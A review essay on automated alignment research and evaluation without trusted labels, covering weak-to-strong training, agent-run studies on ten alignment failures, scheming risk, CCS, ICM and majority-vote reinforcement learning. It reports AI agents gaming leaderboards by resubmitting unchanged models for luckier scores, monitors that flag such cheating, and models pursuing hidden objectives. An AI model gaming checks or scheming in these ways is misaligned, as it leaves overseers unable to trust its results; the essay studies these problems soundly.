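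The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which responses people find helpful. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as a trial of the most effective method. According to the technical report, the method tested was the label-correcting one, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

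Wen and colleagues found that the production model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the strong model had given response A a 52% chance instead of 80%, the corrected figure would be 42%, and the supervisor's choice of B would stand. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew. They had only asked it to choose between A and B without reasoning first.

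This explanation is plausible but untested, and it rests on a single trial. The failure also fits their broader observation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used in the search. Trying the other ways of questioning the model would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Ten alignment failures and a separate audit

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to make small chatbots behave better. They first published the study under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours,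 and each method could train the chatbot for about half an hour on one processor.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. It then combined these results with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't do well by improving just one benchmark. A method that closed 64% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 1% on a third would score 16%, compared with 43% under an ordinary average. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

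Chen and colleagues gave their agents less access to the tests than agents had in the April study. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and they submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers. Before training, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. The system froze this paper, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale after seeing the result. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or training examples from a stronger model.

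One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden throughout the search. The method at the top of the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and they acknowledge that this made it a validation set. They therefore tested the chosen methods again with Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents scenarios, talks with the chatbot and scores its worst behaviour. They did not use the results of this audit to select anything. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

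The audit is much better evidence than the leaderboard, but it isn't fully independent, because the agents, the monitors and the auditor were all Claude models and may miss the same problems. The ban on training data from stronger models at least removes the most direct route for the kind of preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured.

### The best of 150 methods

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had each published on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents had feedback that the people lacked. They also say that the agents' score is biased upward, since it is the best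 of roughly 150 noisy scores.

A rough calculation shows how large this bias could be. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each. With four such benchmarks, an untrained accuracy of 50% and a trained accuracy of 70%, chance errors in the combined score would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be 8 or 9 points too high. The real methods varied in quality, so the bias is probably smaller. It can't explain the result for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), where the agents' best method closed 67% of the distance and the best human idea closed 10%. For sycophancy, where the figures were 26% and 12%, chance could account for a good part of the lead.

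For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the leaderboard | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

*Petri scores from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, based on 100 audits per method.*

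The method from the middle of the leaderboard made the chatbots much safer than the one from the bottom did. The top method did little better than the middle one, and for deception it scored slightly worse, though well within the margin of error. We would expect this if the leaderboard gains from the middle to the top came mostly from luck or from features of particular benchmarks. But with only four methods for each of two failures, slow but real improvement could produce the same pattern.

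The agents sometimes tried to exploit luck. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and in 26 of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The rate covers only cheating that the monitor could detect, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

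### What a trusted benchmark has to measure

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents submit a model and never see the test questions | Fitting the answers to individual questions | Agents can still choose methods by their scores |
| Agents describe the method before training | Changing the rationale afterwards | They can describe and try many methods |
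| Several benchmarks count toward the score | Improving on one benchmark only | All the benchmarks may miss the same problem |
| A separate audit comes last | Reporting a score inflated by selection | The auditor may misjudge the behaviour |

All four safeguards help show that an improvement goes beyond the scores used in the search. Whether it is the improvement people want depends on the benchmarks and audit, which the researchers must choose.

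That choice strongly affects whether improvements generalize. In one test, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, and their best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, where the negative figure means the chatbot got worse. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which ones will lead to general improvements.

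A benchmark can also reward the wrong behaviour. In a week-long search with a 32-billion-parameter model, the top submission scored 48 for combined safety but failed a check for refusing harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 22. The researchers had added this check in advance because they knew a chatbot can look safer just by refusing more. In the April study, nobody had foreseen the agents' shortcuts, so the study had no checks for them.

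A check for a known problem can be too weak to detect it. All ten reported chatbots became worse at following precise instructions, five by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed because the test had only 200 prompts, so these drops were within its margin of error.

Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the distance to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. But Petri's scores guided this search, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent final test. This makes the 65% weaker evidence than the audits of the small chatbots.

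The paper's revised version describes its benchmarks more cautiously. The original said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a method worked, while the revision refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The change is an improvement because people chose the benchmarks and language models graded many of the answers.

### Research that nobody can grade reliably

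Some of the most important work in alignment has no benchmark. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next is safe. The agents and their human colleagues must estimate the probability that the next system is scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the research.

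Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the opportunity to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the system's behaviour in use. Bowkis and colleagues call such work a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear standard of success and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Griffin (2026) explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that the most direct feedback comes from deploying a system fully and measuring the effect, but that this is also the least safe way to get it.

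Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose that scheming initially seems as likely as not, and that ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1:1,024, a risk of about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption and provide no evidence, the risk is about 5%, some fifty times higher, even though every experiment was carried out correctly.

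People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. The remaining errors may not resemble human ones, and agents with the same training may all make them. Agents can also produce more papers than people can carefully check, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. In most sciences, later results would expose many of the errors, but in alignment research people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

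The strength of this argument depends on how much of the final safety judgement is impossible to check. Bowkis and colleagues accept that the evidence could be simple, with one experiment settling the matter, or so interconnected that people must weigh it all together. They don't estimate how often agents will make undetected errors, so their paper shows how the plan could fail but not how likely it is to fail.

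The two studies of automated researchers avoid this problem by design. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks partly for this reason, and say that without them the agents would have nothing to improve against. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) classifies running experiments toward a given goal as empirical research, and working out the goal and how to measure it as conceptual research. In both automated-researcher studies, people did the conceptual research before the agents started.

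### Can gradable problems help with the rest?

Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that weak-to-strong training is itself a method for learning from flawed supervision. If agents discover a version that works across many gradable tasks, researchers could use it, with human judgements as the weak labels, to train models on tasks that nobody can grade well, such as planning a research project. The trained models could then evaluate research that is harder to grade.

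Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, makes a broader version of the argument. People have a good record of evaluating ordinary experimental science, and much alignment research is experimental. Automating that research could help researchers automate the conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate. This version doesn't depend on a single training method, so a failure of weak-to-strong training would not refute it.

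Anthropic's plan becomes difficult when researchers apply a method to tasks without labels. PGR can't show whether the method still works there, because there is no ceiling to measure. Bowkis and colleagues make the general point that researchers can't directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task they can't evaluate. In the April results, one method did well on chat and mathematics but hurt performance on code, and the researchers could see this only because they had labels for code.

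Testing on more subjects would help. If a method succeeded on 30 out of 30 new tasks, one could be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about one in ten tasks of the same kind. But tasks that nobody can grade may differ from the tested ones in ways that affect the method. In particular, people may make systematic errors on them, which a strong model could learn to copy.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest research tasks that could bring the test closer to the real problem. Some are hard for a novice to judge but easy for an expert. Others come from research completed after a model's training data ended, so the answer is known but the model hasn't read it. Researchers could train a model on novices' judgements, using a method developed on other subjects, and have experts score it only at the end. A failure would be strong evidence against the bootstrapping plan, while a success would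 support it, assuming that a method which corrects novices' mistakes can also correct mistakes that experts share.

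## Methods that claim to need no labels

If nobody can supply trustworthy labels for a task, developers can try unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to report what it knows without giving it any correct labels for that task. They hope that the model has already learned a good deal about what is true, so that they only need to find this knowledge. The training algorithms run without labels, but researchers have often used labels to prepare the data, to pick a prompt or a layer of the network, or to decide which of a classifier's two outputs means "true".

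### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which answers yes-or-no questions from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text. CCS uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right.

1. The program writes out each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
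2. The model reads both texts, and the program records the activations at the last token.
3. The program subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". Without this step, the clearest difference between the two texts would be their last word.
4. The program trains a probe, a small classifier that converts activations into a probability that the text is true.

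If p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities for the two texts, the loss for each question is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by always answering 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability toward zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

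Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd questions and answers before each prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80% to 71%, but CCS stayed above 80%.

Labels entered this study in several places, including the choice of which side of the probe means "true". The loss is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so it doesn't determine this. Burns and colleagues used labels to score each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy. With 400 test questions, this would raise a probe that guesses at random to only about 52%, but a probe that was wrong 70% of the time would count as right 70% of the time. They also describe a way to identify the "true" side without labels. If two statements land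 on opposite sides, exactly one of them is true, so the claim that both are true is false and should land on the "false" side.

They also used labels to balance each dataset, so that both answers were equally common. The balance matters for the subtraction in step 3. Suppose some feature of the activations is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If half the questions have the answer "yes", the feature averages 0 over the "Yes" texts, and subtracting the average changes nothing. If every question has the answer "yes", the average is +1, and subtracting it erases the feature. The balance also helped the models' direct answers, because setting the cut-off so that half of them were "yes" raised their accuracy from 62.8% to the reported 67.2%.

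Other choices needed no labels, such as training each probe ten times and keeping the run with the lowest loss. But when Burns and colleagues tested how few examples CCS needs, they trained on the prompt that gave the most accurate direct answers, and identifying that prompt requires labels.

### Features other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth, because any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect loss. For example, a probe could output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for all others. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero whatever the right answers are.

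The proof shows that such a probe can exist, but whether training finds it depends on which features stand out most in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, while many of the CCS probes learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

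In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the instructions and added no distracting feature. On questions that invite common misconceptions, a prompt asking for literal interpretation gave higher accuracy than the default prompt. A user without labels would have had no principled way to choose between the two prompts.

The original CCS results also suggest that the method succeeds mainly because the feature it finds is prominent. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most and takes no account of logical consistency. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between paired activations and got 70.1%, about one point less than CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature inside language models. Truth was evidently prominent on their datasets, but those were standard benchmarks with clear answers. *Cluster-norm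 for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, and that the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. To predict what people write, a language model has to represent what many different people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They attribute to Burns the reply that a model will have few features this consistent, so a developer could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. They think there are too many for that. Neither side has counted them. Even if there are few, the developer would still have to recognise the right one, which is hard without labels for questions that people can't answer.

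### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels that make sense together. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives each possible set of labels a score:

score = α × Σ ln P(label | example, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a label after reading the other examples with their labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If the model can predict each of four labels with 90% confidence from the other three, the sum is 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42. If it is 60% confident, the sum is −2.04. The score is therefore higher when the labels follow a single pattern the model recognises. Identical labels for every example would also be easy to predict, but the penalty for contradictions discourages them.

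The search goes like this:

1. The program gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, such as two different answers to one problem both marked as true, the program tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best.
4. If the score rises, the new label stays. If it falls, the label may still stay, but this becomes less likely for larger falls and later in the search.
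5. When the search ends, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
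| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

*Test accuracy in per cent with Llama 3 models. For Alpaca, the first column shows training on crowdworkers' labels instead.*

Five people who attempted the last task were right only 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that training on human labels would have missed. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model, then used that reward model to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. One of Anthropic's production reward models gave this version about the same average score as one trained with human labels. The ICM version scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

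Wen and colleagues write that they first thought the results too good to be true. They reran the algorithm on files without labels, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code and a different model. They adjusted α by how fast the search progressed, without using validation data. The table's CCS figures do depend on correct labels, since they come from the most accurate layer for each task, but this favours CCS and so can't explain ICM's lead. It is less clear whether Wen and colleagues chose the number of starting labels without using correct labels. They found that starting with none, or with every example labelled, worked badly, and they presumably needed correct labels to see that.

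The choice of task matters more. Wen and colleagues built a task that they expected ICM to fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because this rule was unrelated to the model's concept of a good poem. The method finds a concept already prominent in the model, and on the four tasks in the table that concept happened to be close to the one the researchers wanted.

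How closely ICM matches training on correct labels also depends on the amount of data. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared ICM with simpler methods that share some of its ingredients. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels improved more than the unsupervised methods did. They suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, which elicitation can't do.

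### Three tests of harder conditions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard benchmarks are too easy for these methods because truth is usually the most prominent feature, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has an answer that the model can give. They built datasets without these advantages and tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

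Some of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tried prompt the model to judge a claim. The most elaborate of these, bootstrapping, shows the model examples that it labelled in earlier rounds, and takes much less compute than ICM. Other methods, including CCS and PCA, train probes. They trained one probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would also work on harder questions, which they call easy-to-hard generalization. They also tried combining this method with CCS, and pooling the predictions of up to 256 probes.

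**Prominent features other than truth.** In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options. Adding that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In a test on statements by politicians, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only pooled PCA probes avoided this. On a dataset of rude comments, most methods detected toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

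**Unbalanced training sets.** Someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets of computer command sequences in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They measured how often each method rated a safe sequence as safer than a malicious one, where guessing would give 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe, which never used the unbalanced data, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger model and 0.67 with the smaller one.

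The results for mathematics were less consistent. CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as expected from the argument about subtracting averages. When every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with balanced data, although by the same argument they should have failed. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

**Questions without an answer.** The third dataset mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as views on gun rights. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

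relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics) / Var(equal mixture of both)

where Var is the variance of the scores. If the mathematics scores had a variance of 9 and the political ones a variance of 1, with the same average, the result would be 4.5 / 5 = 90%. If a method treated the two alike, it would be 50%. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well. According to the researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), bootstrapping ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct.

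No technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM or any other method that fine-tunes the model, so such methods might do better. They concede that some of the datasets are unrealistic, particularly the mixture of mathematics and politics.

Even this study used labels to set up its probes. For every probe, Canavan and colleagues read the activations from the layer where CCS did best on the original mathematics dataset, and for the unsupervised probes they used correct labels to decide which direction meant "true". Both choices helped the probes, so the poor results, if anything, overstate how well the probes work. But the choice of layer may exaggerate the drop between the original and modified mathematics problems, because that layer probably did well on the original ones partly by chance.

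### Failures that nobody would notice

Suppose a company wants to find out whether its AI agents are breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't recognise. It trains a probe without labels, but the probe learns to detect an agent's confident tone. The loss is low, the verdicts are confident and consistent, and retraining the probe may well give the same verdicts. Nothing the company can measure distinguishes this probe from one that detects crimes. Canavan and colleagues use the same application as an example and warn that an inadequate method could go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

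They needed labels for both political leaning and accuracy to discover that their own methods had followed political leaning. They recommend testing new methods on datasets that include the difficulties of the intended application. This would reveal known weaknesses, but they acknowledge that real tasks could pose difficulties nobody has foreseen.

### Rewards from majority votes

Label-free methods can also train a model to reason. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question 64 times. The program treats the most common answer as correct and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Training uses the test questions, which a user would also have, but not their answers.

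TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model's average over three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly.

At the start of training, the most common answer on the AIME was correct only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues explain this with "lucky hits". Suppose the correct answer is 7, and ten attempts give 5 twice, 7 once and seven other numbers once each. The program wrongly rewards the two 5s and wrongly gives the 7 nothing, but it correctly gives the other seven attempts 0, so 70% of the rewards are right. That figure overstates how well the method works, because the only attempts it rewards are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer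 can then gain votes from one round to the next.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that rewarding a model for giving its own majority answer makes that answer more likely, whether it is right or wrong. With a KL penalty of strength β, a fully optimized update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 20% would rise to 40%, 65% and 83% in three updates. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its confidence as the reward, its answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its first answer.

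They also found that training on problems where the model mostly rewarded wrong answers could still correct its answers to two other problems. But those were the only two of the 25 problems where training on the problem itself had already turned a wrong answer into a right one. The result is therefore little evidence of how often such training would correct answers to new problems.

### Late collapse and the choice of checkpoint

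With a larger training set of about 17,000 problems, training on majority votes at first worked about as well as training on correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. He et al. saw accuracy rise and then fall in the same way with five label-free rewards. One that favoured probable answers made the model's responses too short, and two that penalised uncertainty made the model repeat itself. Nearly every setting they tried led to a decline, and the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

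Training on small datasets was less prone to collapse, which may partly explain why TTRL works on a short competition. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also finds that collapse gets worse with more training problems, and attributes this to how learning on one problem affects the others.

The reported accuracy therefore depends on when training stops, and as in weak-to-strong training, stopping at the peak would require correct answers. Zuo and colleagues set the length of training by the size of the dataset, from 10 passes for the largest mathematics benchmark to 80 for the AIME, and they don't mention choosing checkpoints by accuracy in the main text. However, they report failed runs on the AIME with other settings, and the correct answers may have helped them find settings that worked. They could also have recognised the failed runs without answers, because the model's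 outputs stayed unusually varied throughout.

He et al. report accuracy throughout training, so their conclusions don't depend on choosing a favourable checkpoint. They tuned the settings for each reward separately, which makes the eventual collapse more convincing. But a user has no such curve, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

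He and colleagues expect more from rewards that come from outside the model, such as those based on running a program or checking a proof. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds a check of this kind to majority voting, so that the tool's result can override a wrong majority answer. This removes the need for human labels wherever a tool can check the answer, but unsupervised elicitation is most needed for questions that no tool can check.

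## Fields that withheld the labels and measured again

Researchers in four other fields of machine learning routinely tuned their methods with answers that a user would lack, before alignment researchers did the same. In each field, someone repeated the experiments with only the information a user would have. Simple baselines usually did better in these tests than the published results had suggested, and some rankings changed. The effect on later practice varied by field.

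### More labels for tuning than for training

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A hospital may have 100,000 scans but only enough specialists' time to label a few hundred. To test a method, researchers usually take a fully labelled dataset and discard most of the training labels. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* that researchers often kept all the labels in the validation set. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, many papers trained with 1,000 labels and tuned with about 7,000, although anyone who really had 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

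Large validation sets help because the methods differ so little. Oliver and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. With n validation examples,

P(measured error is off by p or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2np²)

In the worst case, a researcher would need about 18,400 examples to estimate a model's error rate to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. At an error rate of 13%, the normal approximation gives about 4,300, still more than the 4,000 training labels used in the other standard test, CIFAR-10. Oliver and colleagues also scored trained models on small validation sets from SVHN. They could tell some methods apart with 1,000 examples but not with 100, which is a more realistic number for someone with 1,000 training labels.

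Oliver and colleagues then gave 1,000 tuning trials to each semi-supervised method and to an ordinary classifier that used only the labelled images. An earlier paper had reported that one method, the Π-Model, cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 12.4%. In the new comparison it cut the error from 20.3% to 16.4%, an improvement of about 4 points instead of 22, though a different network may explain part of the change. The best semi-supervised method had an error of 13.1%, while an ordinary classifier first trained on another labelled collection, ImageNet, had an error of 12.1%. They tuned on the usual large validation sets in these comparisons, so the results don't show how the methods would rank under realistic tuning.

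Five years later, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* that oversized validation sets were "still widespread". In one benchmark, researchers trained on as few as 80 labelled images of kidney cells and tuned on 23,640. Huang and colleagues compared 16 methods on four medical datasets, keeping validation sets no larger than the training sets and giving every method the same number of computing hours. Tuning still helped, and MixMatch gave the most reliable improvements. Oliver and colleagues' warning that extensive tuning with so few labels might be "somewhat futile" now looks too pessimistic. However, three of the four datasets had as many labels for validation as for training, a ratio at which Oliver and colleagues could also tell some methods apart.

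Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, still describe tuning in the field as unstandardized. They choose settings without any validation labels. For each combination of settings, they compute seven statistics from the model's features and outputs on unlabelled images, rank the combinations by each statistic, and keep the combination with the best average rank. Under this rule, fine-tuning a pretrained image model on a few labelled images per class often matched methods that also used the unlabelled images. The rule could be unfair to those methods, though, because they have more settings that could be chosen badly. In semi-supervised learning the user has some labels by definition, so banning labelled validation data is stricter than necessary. Huang and colleagues' limit on the size of the validation set is closer to what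 a hospital would face.

### A test domain that nobody has seen

Researchers in domain generalization want a classifier to work on a kind of data that was absent from its training, such as scans from a new hospital. They train on several sources, called domains, and test on another. This makes model selection difficult, because the settings that work best on the training domains may not be best on the new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that some papers didn't explain how they had chosen their settings, so the test data may have played a part. They compared three rules:

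- **Training domains.** Hold back a fifth of the images from each training domain, and keep the model that does best on them.
- **Left-out domain.** Train several times with the same settings, leaving out a different training domain each time. Keep the settings that do best, on average, on the domain left out.
- **Test domain.** Keep the model that does best on a fifth of the images from the test domain. This is an oracle, because a user would have no such images.

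They applied the rules to nine algorithms on seven image datasets, with 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. One of the nine algorithms was plain training, which pools the domains and ignores the differences between them.

| Algorithm | Training domains | Left-out domain | Test domain |
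|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

*Average accuracy in per cent on unseen domains, by selection rule. CORAL, MMD and DANN try to make the features of different domains look alike. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain.*

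No algorithm beat plain training by more than a point under any rule. Plain training also beat the best published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points, though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this partly to a larger network and more varied training images.

The oracle changed the ranking of some algorithms. IRM was a point behind plain training when the researchers selected settings on the training domains, but slightly ahead when they selected them on the test domain. The reversal comes entirely from one dataset, Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. There the oracle raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2% and plain training's from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, plain training leads IRM by 1.1 points on average without the oracle and by 1.8 with it. The oracle probably helps IRM on Colored MNIST because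 a model that relies on colour does well on held-back images from the training domains, so selecting on those images rejects the settings that make IRM ignore colour. Accuracy on the test domain shows which settings those are.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They still allowed oracle results as a step in research, if researchers label them as such and limit access to the test domain. In their own oracle runs, they tested each algorithm on the test domain 20 times, once per combination of settings, and did not use the test domain to decide when to stop training.

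The critique had an effect here. The researchers released their code as a test suite, DomainBed, and many later papers follow its procedure. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) and *DSP-Reg* (2026) all choose their models on the training domains. How to choose well is still an open problem, which *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) studies by keeping the training method fixed and changing only how the settings are chosen. A shared suite with a built-in rule probably had more influence than the argument alone, since following the rule takes less work than inventing a new one.

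*Moment Alignment* (2025) disputes the rule. It reports results selected on the test domain in its main text and those selected on the training domains in an appendix. It argues that selecting on the test domain is more realistic, because few people would deploy a model without checking it on at least a small sample from the domain where they will use it. This is a reasonable objection to a total ban, since a hospital that buys a classifier can label fifty of its own scans. But a fifth of a benchmark domain can be much more than fifty images, and anyone with labelled images from the new domain could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that the easiest approach for someone who wanted to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set. A fair comparison would therefore state the size of the sample and include a baseline that trains on it.

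### Prompts chosen with hidden examples

By 2021, language models could learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning. The results depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and researchers often chose that wording using many more labelled examples than the model received. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) tested how well models perform when researchers, too, have only the handful of examples to guide their choice.

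In the main test, nine models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, completed factual sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was". Each of the 41 kinds of fact had about 12 possible wordings and five labelled examples. One rule for choosing a wording, cross-validation, has the model predict each example from the other four and keeps the wording that makes the correct answers most probable. The other rule, minimum description length, has the model predict each example from those before it.

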